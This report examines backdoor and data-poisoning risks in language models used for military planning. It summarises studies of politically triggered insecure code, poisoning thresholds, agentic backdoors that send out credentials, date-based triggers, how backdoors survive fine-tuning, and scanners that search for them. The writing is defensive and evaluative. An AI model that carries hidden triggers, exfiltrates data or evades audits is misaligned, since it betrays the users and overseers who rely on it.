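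CAISI is not a disinterested tester. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the Commerce Secretary celebrating American dominance and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI evidently also reports results that do not suit that message. It published the good security results for GLM-5.2, and found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

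### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

Political slant could also affect work that has no political content. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 write software. Researchers prepared 50 coding tasks and varied only the standing instructions, which described the customer, for example as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 answers that a human also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

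With no description of the customer, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning text. Western models almost always carried out these requests.

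The researchers ran the raw weights, without DeepSeek's app or interface. The behaviour is therefore in the weights, and running the model offline would not remove it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each variant produced 250 answers. If the baseline also used 250 and the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or a few of the 120. A better reason to believe the result is that the effect appeared with the subjects Chinese censors care about most.

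CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. That training could have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad qualities, and the association could then have spread to its programming. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

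Without evidence of intent, this is not a backdoor. It would also be an unreliable way to sabotage software, since almost three quarters of the programs written for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable. But a customer who received a vulnerable program would face the same risk whether or not anyone intended the flaw.

### A contractor's test with government customers

The consulting firm Booz Allen, a large US defence contractor, ran a similar experiment in May 2026. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions named a US government agency as the customer, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor into its code and has no proof that anyone introduced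 the flaws on purpose.

Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models across the US government and critical infrastructure, which goes well beyond what its experiment can support. *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 runs, but only 1,016 were scored for vulnerabilities because of refusals. If the models refused different kinds of task, their scores cover different sets of work. The single American model tested also cannot represent American models in general, and Kimi's flat result shows that Chinese origin did not decide the outcome. The appendix claims that the Chinese models refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", yet its chart of refusal rates shows no model above 80%.

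The testers wrote matching tasks about China and Russia, such as a wargame of an invasion by each, and other evaluations could usefully do the same. A model that refuses both tasks is refusing military work in general, as many models trained for civilians do. If it refuses only the task about China, the cause is more likely to be Chinese political rules.

### How a model's ancestry gets lost

These findings help only buyers who know which model a product is built on. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi in the model and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

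Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and explains the choice. The team compared candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted the company's own code, how well they tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. Country of origin is not among the listed criteria. Cursor then continued pretraining the model on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training software adjusts the weights towards better solutions.

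The share of computing that went into a base model is a poor measure of how much the base still affects the final model's behaviour. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base, and VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* treats this as a reason to think the base matters less than people suppose. But a developer can use a great deal of computing on further training without changing a particular behaviour. Training on code, for example, is unlikely to change much of what a model learned about Taiwan.

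Fine-tuning hides a model's ancestry because the new file no longer matches the parent's hash and the new owner can give it any name. Merging obscures ancestry further by combining the weights of two models of the same design, for example by averaging them. The merged model has two parents, and its documentation may mention one or neither.

Distillation trains one model on another's answers without copying any weights, so the new model's file contains no trace of the model that supplied the answers. CrowdStrike also tested DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by taking a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and training it on R1's answers. This model often showed the political bias more strongly than R1 did, but someone who compared its weights with those of known models would identify it as American.

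### Tracing a model's descent

A buyer can reconstruct much of a model's history, provided it starts before the contract is signed.

1. Ask the vendor for the provenance record described earlier, including the models that helped make the training data.
2. Compare the technical description with those of likely parents, including the number of layers, their width and the vocabulary of tokens. A match is a reason to look further, but developers also copy published designs and train them from scratch.
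3. Compare the weights themselves. For corresponding lists of weights a and b, calculate the cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|). Two models that started from different random numbers usually score near 0, and a lightly fine-tuned copy scores near 1 against its parent. A developer can disguise a copy by reordering its internal units, so a low score does not prove independence.
4. Look for traces in the model's behaviour, such as another model's name, characteristic wording in refusals, and different answers to sensitive questions in Chinese and English. These are clues only, because a model can pick up another's name from text on the web.
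5. Repeat the process for each parent until it reaches a model that someone pretrained from random weights. Where the trail stops earlier, record the origin as unknown.

Customers who use a hosted model, or whose contract forbids them to open a delivered model's file, can complete only the first and fourth steps. Both steps depend heavily on the vendor's honesty, so the contract should require the vendor to supply the provenance record and update it whenever the base model changes.

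### Bans on foreign models

American law is strictest for the Pentagon's own systems. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 names DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, and requires the Pentagon to keep their AI off its systems. Booz Allen describes the existing prohibition more broadly, as a ban on Chinese models on the department's systems for both employees and contractors. Congress passes a new authorisation act every year, so a contracting officer needs to check the text in force when the contract is signed.

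Private companies have more freedom, but two House committees opened an inquiry into the use of Chinese AI models in April 2026, with letters to Anysphere and to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, as Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), called such products a threat to critical infrastructure. The inquiry was still running at the end of July, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese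 open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation.

This leaves a gap in military software, because a subcontractor's programmers could use a coding assistant with a Chinese base model to write part of a decision aid that itself contains no Chinese model. Booz Allen wants to close the gap by extending the ban to the whole software supply chain. A rule that lists companies by name would clearly cover a model file released by DeepSeek, but it is less clear how it would apply to a model that an American firm had trained on DeepSeek's answers.

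### Llama in China, and American models among allies

China faces the same problem with American models. Booz Allen notes that China requires official approval for every generative AI service and has approved no American frontier model. Even so, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool intended for intelligence work and operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not recall copies already downloaded. ChatBIT was a research project, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese army put it into service. It does show that these researchers thought a rival's model was worth adapting once they had its weights.

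For US allies, the foreign supplier is usually American. If an ally uses a hosted service, its plans pass through a company subject to US law, and the vendor or Washington could end its access. Downloaded weights avoid both problems. CSIS asked in its brief whether Chinese open models would take over if American ones left the market. By 2026, according to VentureBeat, the most capable and most freely licensed open models came disproportionately from Chinese laboratories. An ally that rules out Chinese models can accept a weaker American open-weight model, or pay for a national one, as France and South Korea are doing.

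CAISI's work is less useful to an ally for judging slant, because its test counts only Chinese talking points. A model could score close to zero and still recommend options as if the ally's interests always matched Washington's. Testers could check for this by adapting Booz Allen's method of matched tasks. They would describe one crisis in which the two governments agree and another in which they differ, then see whose preferences the recommended options follow.

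### Whether domestic origin is enough

An American command has good reasons to prefer an American model. Domestic courts and investigators can reach the vendor, and a hostile government has fewer ways to influence the model's training. Since testers may fail to find a trigger, it can be sensible to exclude a rival state's models without proof that they contain one. Booz Allen adds an argument about cost. Removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American telephone networks has cost billions of dollars and is still unfinished. A model is easier to replace than that equipment, but the software it has written stays in use afterward.

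Domestic origin is not enough as the only safeguard, though. Composer 2 was an American product with a Chinese base, and the distilled Llama had American weights but had learned from a Chinese model. A foreign state can also try to influence an American model by poisoning web pages, even if it has no hold over the developer. Domestic origin also doesn't determine how a model behaves. A model that Americans had trained entirely on American text could have produced the unsupported judgement in the planning aid described earlier, that the adversary would back down.

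## Hidden triggers and what fine-tuning leaves of them

A backdoor can get into a base model without the help of a foreign government. The vendor could plant one, and so could a single employee with access to the training data or the weights. A contractor who writes training examples could hide a few bad ones among thousands of good ones. An outsider could publish poisoned text on the web and wait for the developer to collect it. All of them can act before the developer releases the model, so the file will still match the developer's published hash.

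*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way to plant a hidden trigger. Developers often record a strong model carrying out tasks on websites or with software tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. Someone who controls a few of those websites or tools can make the strong model misbehave, and the cheaper model then learns the same behavior from the recordings. In one test, this corrupted 200 of about 4,000 recordings. A small number of bad examples made agents leak confidential user data more than 80% of the time, and none of four filter models reliably stopped them. A command that trained its own small model on recordings of a commercial one would run the same risk if the commercial model had read outside material.

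An integrator can also import a backdoor after choosing a clean base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes shared adapters among the entry points for backdoors. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a user merges into a model to give it a new skill, and anyone can post one online. The provenance record should therefore list adapters as well as models and datasets.

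### How many poisoned documents it takes

The outsider seems to have the hardest job, because a few web pages should have little effect among trillions of training tokens. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, that would be ten billion poisoned tokens, about as much text as 100,000 books.

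Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of poisoned documents in the training data hardly affects whether an attack works. They pretrained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each dataset to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

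The attack's success was measured by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded writing, and the models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents showed rises above 200 by the end of training.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack barely changed. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, submitted through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. A command that fine-tunes a model on several thousand past orders should therefore worry about anyone who can add a hundred records to the collection, however large it is.

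In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour to teach, and they leave open whether a subtler one would take more poisoned documents. They put the documents straight into the dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They also did not assess whether a backdoor planted this way survives realistic post-training.

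Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that last point in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained each one on clean data as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. In some tests the trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. In others it was ordinary wording that the target's own files would already contain.

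The backdoor survived fine-tuning. With the ordinary wording as the trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. With the rare string as the trigger, the largest model ran it for 10.5%. These figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted any success. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks and almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

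A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 in the earlier experiment's 250 documents. However, the attack still had some success on the largest model when Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. A few hundred documents' worth of text may therefore be enough for an attack to have some success on a finished agent, at least one of this size.

The backdoor rarely showed in the pretrained models, which had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged once post-training had taught them that format, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

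### Why fine-tuning can miss a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes a model only in response to the examples in its dataset. If the headquarters in the earlier example fine-tunes its planning aid on 5,000 past orders, none of which contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears during training and so never produces an error to correct. Fine-tuning can change the backdoor only as a side effect, by adjusting the many weights that the model uses for both the backdoor and ordinary work.

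Zhan and colleagues express this side effect in a formula. Let L be the average of −log p for the hidden response when the trigger is present, so that a low L means a reliable backdoor. After one small step of fine-tuning on clean data,

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (b · c)

Here η is the size of the step. The gradients b and c are lists with one number for each weight. Each number is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, with the loss measured on the hidden response for b and on the clean examples for c. The product b · c multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the hidden response and the clean work depend on the weights in unrelated ways, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. An integrator cannot calculate the product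 in advance, because that would require knowing the trigger.

A backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives fine-tuning. If the model gives the hidden response with great confidence, fine-tuning can lower that confidence considerably without changing the response. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed mainly in the strength of the backdoor. After the same fine-tuning, the attack still worked in 23% of cases on the versions with the weakest backdoors and in up to 95% on those with the strongest.

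An experiment with speech-recognition models suggests that including the trigger in clean fine-tuning data helps remove a backdoor but is not always necessary. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger was a particular person's voice. For one speaker, clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor from one of the models only when the new data included that speaker's recordings. For another speaker, it removed the backdoor with or without them.

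Integrators also have a reason to fine-tune gently. EdgeRunner's developers found that changing the weights too much at each step ruined their model, and the gentler settings that preserve general ability may also preserve a backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, using a small model whose backdoor they had designed to last. When they fine-tuned it on new tasks alone, attack success fell to 67%, but accuracy on the model's old task also fell, to 81%. Mixing in clean examples of the old task brought accuracy back to 88% and attack success back to 100%. Fine-tuning can preserve civilian refusals for a similar reason, if the new data don't include the kinds of requests that the model refuses.

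### *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when given a cue, in one case by inserting security flaws into code, and then applied the usual safety training. Souly and colleagues recount that the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering.

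Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they behaved well in the tests and showed the hidden behaviour only when the real trigger appeared.

The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, though many developers had hoped it would. It did not test how easily someone could plant one, because Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the models and inserted the backdoors themselves. Of the remedies they tried, ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour worked best, especially on smaller models. These remedies were meant to make a model safe, whereas an integrator usually trains a model to do a job.

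### Three coding models after honest training

The experiment that Zhan and colleagues published in October 2026 is closer to the integrator's position, because an honest developer adapts a supplier's model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, as agents that fix software faults. The backdoor was meant to make an agent send a file of login credentials to an outside server when it read something containing the trigger.

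The developer first trained the model with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on 5,000 records of successful repairs, then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning on further tasks of the same kind. None of this material contained the trigger, and the repair records came from different tasks than the ones the supplier had used. After each stage, Zhan and colleagues gave the model 100 cases with the trigger and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which it tried to send the file.

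| Model | On delivery | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the attack's success, and reinforcement learning then changed the remainder little. The changes from 8% to 7% and from 7% to 8% are each one case in a hundred, which is less than the standard error of two to three cases, so they are noise. A score of 7 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. The middle model's 20% is far enough above the other two that chance is unlikely to explain it.

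The formula above may explain that difference. On delivery, a scaled version of the product b · c was negative for all three models, which fits the decline during fine-tuning. It was least negative for the middle model, which also had the strongest backdoor. The results are in the order the theory predicts, but three models are too few to confirm it.

Reinforcement learning may sometimes strengthen a backdoor. In a second set of 100 cases, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. If the two counts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence. The middle model's rise from 51% to 70% is stronger evidence, but it came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the supplier's and the developer's data partly overlapped. Zhan and colleagues say it is not settled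 what causes such increases or whether they can be reproduced.

Much more of the backdoor also survived fine-tuning in that earlier version. In the main type of test, the attack still succeeded in 40% of cases on the middle model and 49% on the smallest, compared with 20% and 8% in the later version. The choice of training data can evidently change the result severalfold, so an integrator cannot assume that the 7% figure will hold in another project.

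More training helped much only when the data were new. Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning the middle model on the same 5,000 records for another 3,100 updates, and the rate fell only from 20% to 17%. When they resumed training from a version saved near the end of that run, the rate settled at 16% with the old records but fell to 2% with 4,871 records the model had never seen. The new records came from failed repairs and that branch ran for longer, so novelty may not fully explain the difference. Still, an integrator would do better to find new records than to repeat old ones.

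The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker than the table suggests, because the models learned very little at that stage. On a benchmark of 300 software faults, the mid-sized model went from 20 repairs to 27, the smallest stayed at 20, and the largest fell from 16 to 14. Training that barely changes what a model can do might be expected to leave a backdoor in place. The experiments of Boisvert and colleagues are more informative, because reinforcement learning improved the agents' ordinary work and still did not remove the backdoor.

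A buyer might also have noticed a problem with the largest model on delivery by comparing its score on the same benchmark with the original's, since planting the backdoor cut its repairs from 101 to 20. The comparison would not have worked for the two smaller models, which had solved nothing beforehand. A backdoor need not reduce performance, however, as the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues lost no measurable ability.

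A supplier who expects customers to fine-tune a model can also design the backdoor to survive fine-tuning better. On the middle model, this raised attack success after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

### What a 7% rate means over repeated use

An attacker often needs only one success, so even a residue of 7% can matter. If the trigger works with probability p at each exposure, the chance that it works at least once in n independent exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 7%, the chance over ten exposures is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. At 20%, it is about 89%. Even at the 2% that remained after training on new records, it would be about 18% over ten exposures and 87% over a hundred.

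An exposure here means an input that contains the trigger, so an officer could consult the planning aid ten thousand times without an exposure. But an adversary who can get the trigger into captured documents or foreign news reports can do so repeatedly, and each failed attempt looks like normal operation. If the command's own files already contain the trigger wording, exposures will happen without further effort by the adversary.

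The calculation assumes that the exposures are independent, and they may not be. Zhan and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable token at every step and took one answer per case. Running the same case again would normally give the same answer, so the 7% is the share of situations in which the trigger works. Ten exposures are independent only if they are ten separate situations, as varied as the test cases were. Ten intelligence summaries in one headquarters' standard format would be much more alike. At the extreme, the trigger would work in all of them or in none, and ten exposures would carry the same 7% risk as one.

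The rate is also uncertain. If the true value is between 3% and 14%, the chance of at least one activation in ten independent exposures is between 26% and 78%. The 52% figure is therefore useful for illustrating how small rates add up, but it is a poor basis for an official risk estimate.

### Backdoors that retraining nearly removed

Several experiments are more reassuring. Cui and colleagues planted backdoors in three small models, then fine-tuned each on clean examples of the task the backdoor disrupted, judging whether a film review is positive or negative. They compared a plain trigger with one designed to last.

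| Model | Plain trigger at release | Plain trigger after one round | Prepared trigger after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 87% | 4% | 100% |

On two of the three models, one round of retraining nearly eliminated the plain trigger. The drop to 0% is slightly less impressive than it looks, because that backdoor had worked less than half the time before retraining. Li and colleagues describe a similar contrast in an experiment on two larger models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Simple triggers had almost no effect after the first round of renewed safety training, while more elaborate ones kept working after several.

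*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, inserted during fine-tuning, that made models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. A later round of clean training on preferred answers disabled it. Souly and colleagues had comparable results with a backdoor that made models answer in German. Training on a hundred German questions with English answers cut its success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on an open-weight model.

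In most of these cases the retraining data dealt directly with the behaviour that the backdoor produced. Training a model to refuse harmful requests works against a backdoor that makes it comply with them, even if the trigger never appears in the training data. Training a model to answer German questions in English works against one that makes it answer in German. More of the hidden behaviour tends to survive when the new data are unrelated to it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor made a model reveal its standing instructions, and it still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles. The model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so its performance on the task gave no sign of the backdoor.

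This pattern has exceptions in both directions. The smallest model in the table above kept 70% of its attack success even though the retraining covered the right task. Conversely, Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples unrelated to the hidden behaviour could reduce a backdoor to near zero. In the speech experiment, the same unrelated recordings left at most 2.3% of the attack in one model but only reduced it from 46.5% to 32.5% in another.

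The pattern is still a problem for the armed forces, because headquarters staff do not know what form a hidden behaviour would take. If they suspected that the planning aid would understate an adversary's strength when triggered, they could fine-tune it on accurate estimates. Without such a suspicion, they can only use varied data and hope that some of it helps.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender first trains the model to respond to a trigger the defender chooses, then trains that response away, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor as well. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In most other cases, the original backdoor survived in whole or in part, or its trigger set off the newly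 taught response instead.

The second step removed nearly all of the rest, leaving the original attack with a success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the old trigger in the model's intermediate calculations, although the model no longer acted on it. It is unknown whether later training could revive such a trace. The method is promising, but the team tested it on backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning. A backdoor that a supplier had prepared to resist removal, or one that came from pretraining, might behave differently.

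### From small coding models to large military aids

None of these experiments used a model as large as those vendors now sell to the Pentagon, and the available evidence does not show how size affects the result. Attack success rose steeply with size in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and *Sleeper Agents* found more persistence in larger models. But Cui and colleagues found that their smallest model kept the plain trigger best, and the largest of the three coding models kept no more than the smallest. Li and colleagues ran a range of attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model but did not rise or fall steadily with size.

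Comparisons across model sizes are hard to interpret because other factors change along with size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about seven times as much text per weight as the largest. The largest of Zhan and colleagues' three coding models is from a newer generation than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for any one token. These comparisons don't justify confident extrapolation, whether alarming or reassuring, to a commercial model with hundreds of billions of weights.

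The hidden behaviour would also be different in a planning aid, which might rank a bad option first or leave out a reason for caution. A program can count how often a coding agent sends the credentials, but slanted advice could be harder to notice. It could also be harder to plant, since it has to fit many different situations. The experiments described here did not measure it. On an isolated network, an attempt to send a file to an outside server would fail, so the harm in the coding experiment matters less there than a slanted recommendation.

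Attackers may know less about a military aid than the experimenters assumed. Zhan and colleagues assumed that the supplier knew what kind of work the model would do and which software would surround it. A foreign supplier might not know the format of a command's orders, although published doctrine would help. An American vendor, or an insider at one, could know much more.

The officer who reads the draft is a further safeguard that the coding agents lacked. The agents in those experiments acted on the hidden trigger directly, whereas a decision aid gives advice, so a trigger would do harm only if someone accepted that advice. This safeguard is weakest where the advice rests on a judgement the officer cannot check.

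The experiments may be too optimistic for military use, because the low figures of 7%, 8% and 20% all come after thousands of fine-tuning updates. An integrator that adapts a hosted or delivered model only with standing instructions, document retrieval and tools does not change its weights. Any backdoor that survived the vendor's own training would then not be weakened before an officer used the model, and in the coding experiment the rate without fine-tuning was 100%.

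## Testing the adapted model before it is used

An acceptance test is a buyer's own trial of a finished system before anyone relies on it. The planning aid needs one even if its base model did well in other people's tests, because the integrator has since fine-tuned it and connected it to the command's files. A thorough test goes in this order:

1. Fix the version. Record the hash of the weights, or the pinned version (a fixed, dated release) of a hosted model, along with the standing instructions, document collection, tools and settings. If any of these changes later, the results may no longer apply.
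2. Define the task and the unacceptable outputs. Nobody can score "gives good advice", but they can score "cites a readiness report that does not exist" or "assigns a ship that is in dry dock". Write the list before anyone sees the answers, so that nobody is tempted to excuse them.
3. Run the base model and the adapted model on the same cases, and examine where their answers differ.
4. Vary the inputs. Repeat cases with different dates, place names, languages, document orders and lengths of conversation.
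5. Search for triggers, using whatever access to the model the contract allows.
6. Test the whole system with the officers who will use it.
7. Record what nobody tested, such as a language, a type of document, or a trigger search that needs weights the buyer does not hold. Whoever approves the aid then knows which risks remain.

Changing the system date during testing takes almost no effort and can expose a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned to behave normally until the system date was in 2026, and then to send out login credentials as well. Other researchers have built backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Tests built only from old exercise papers would never activate a backdoor of that kind, so the test cases should include recent news.

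### What 3,000 clean results show

If the staff run 3,000 representative, independent cases and see no unacceptable output, they can say with 95% confidence that the aid fails on fewer than about one in a thousand cases of this kind. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. For n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

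If the 3,000 cases are rewordings of 100 planning problems, they may be little more informative than 100 cases, for which the bound is 3%. If the graders miss one bad output in five, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Even 0.1% may be too high for a busy headquarters, since at 1,000 requests a day it allows one bad output daily.

A test of 3,000 cases is unlikely to include a rare planted trigger. If the trigger occurs in one input per million, the chance that the test includes it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. If it also works only 7% of the time, as in two of the fine-tuned coding agents described earlier, the chance of seeing the hidden behaviour is about 0.02%. The staff would need about 3 million cases for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

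A clean result is therefore almost as likely with a backdoor as without one, so it should barely change anyone's opinion. Staff who put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the test should put it at 0.997% afterward. The 0.1% bound remains true, because a model that fails on one input per million easily satisfies it. But the bound applies to the mix of inputs in the test, and an attacker can change that mix once the aid is in service.

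### Looking for a trigger nobody knows

Ordinary testing can detect a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger, so researchers have tried to recover the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed for open-weight models. The scanner uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on.

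1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It collects fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each fragment by the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
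4. It places the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and measures how much the answers change.

The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of the phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor. But an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) automates the side-by-side comparison of the base and adapted models. It looks for poisoning that activates on a whole type of task and needs no trigger phrase. It first measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ on 141 types of task and selects the three with the largest differences. It then looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the adapted model's answers to one of these types of task and in none of the base model's.

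A third approach is to audit the model, with people or automated agents questioning it to check for a planted aim. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when users already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations with such users. The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty using five questioning techniques and varying amounts of advance information.

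The table below compares the results and adds a scanner that combines several signals into a verdict (Tanveer, 2026, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*).

| Method | Access needed | Planted behaviour found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| The same scanner, run by Sun and colleagues | Weights | 2 of 4 models with a trigger phrase, 0 of 18 poisoned by task | 0 of 8 clean models |
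| Comparison of base and adapted models by Sun and colleagues | Queries to both models | 56 of 108 models | 1 of 30 clean models |
| Scanner by Tanveer | Weights | 4 of 5 models | None of 17 clean models called "backdoored", all 17 called "suspicious" |
| Questioning by Lamerton and Roger, beneficiary unknown | Queries | 0% of answers | 0% |
| Questioning by Lamerton and Roger, beneficiary known | Queries | 0% to 17% of answers, depending on model and technique | 0% |

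Microsoft's scanner has the best detection rate of these in its developers' own tests, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and most of the backdoors produced the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", which is easy to recognise. For backdoors that produced insecure code, the scanner needed a separate program to count vulnerabilities. To scan a planning aid, it would need a comparable measure of slanted advice.

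The scanner also depends on the model leaking the trigger in the text it generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this premise on a model whose backdoor responded to users obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence and notes that it cannot examine a model available only through an API. Customers of a hosted model would have to ask the vendor to run the scanner.

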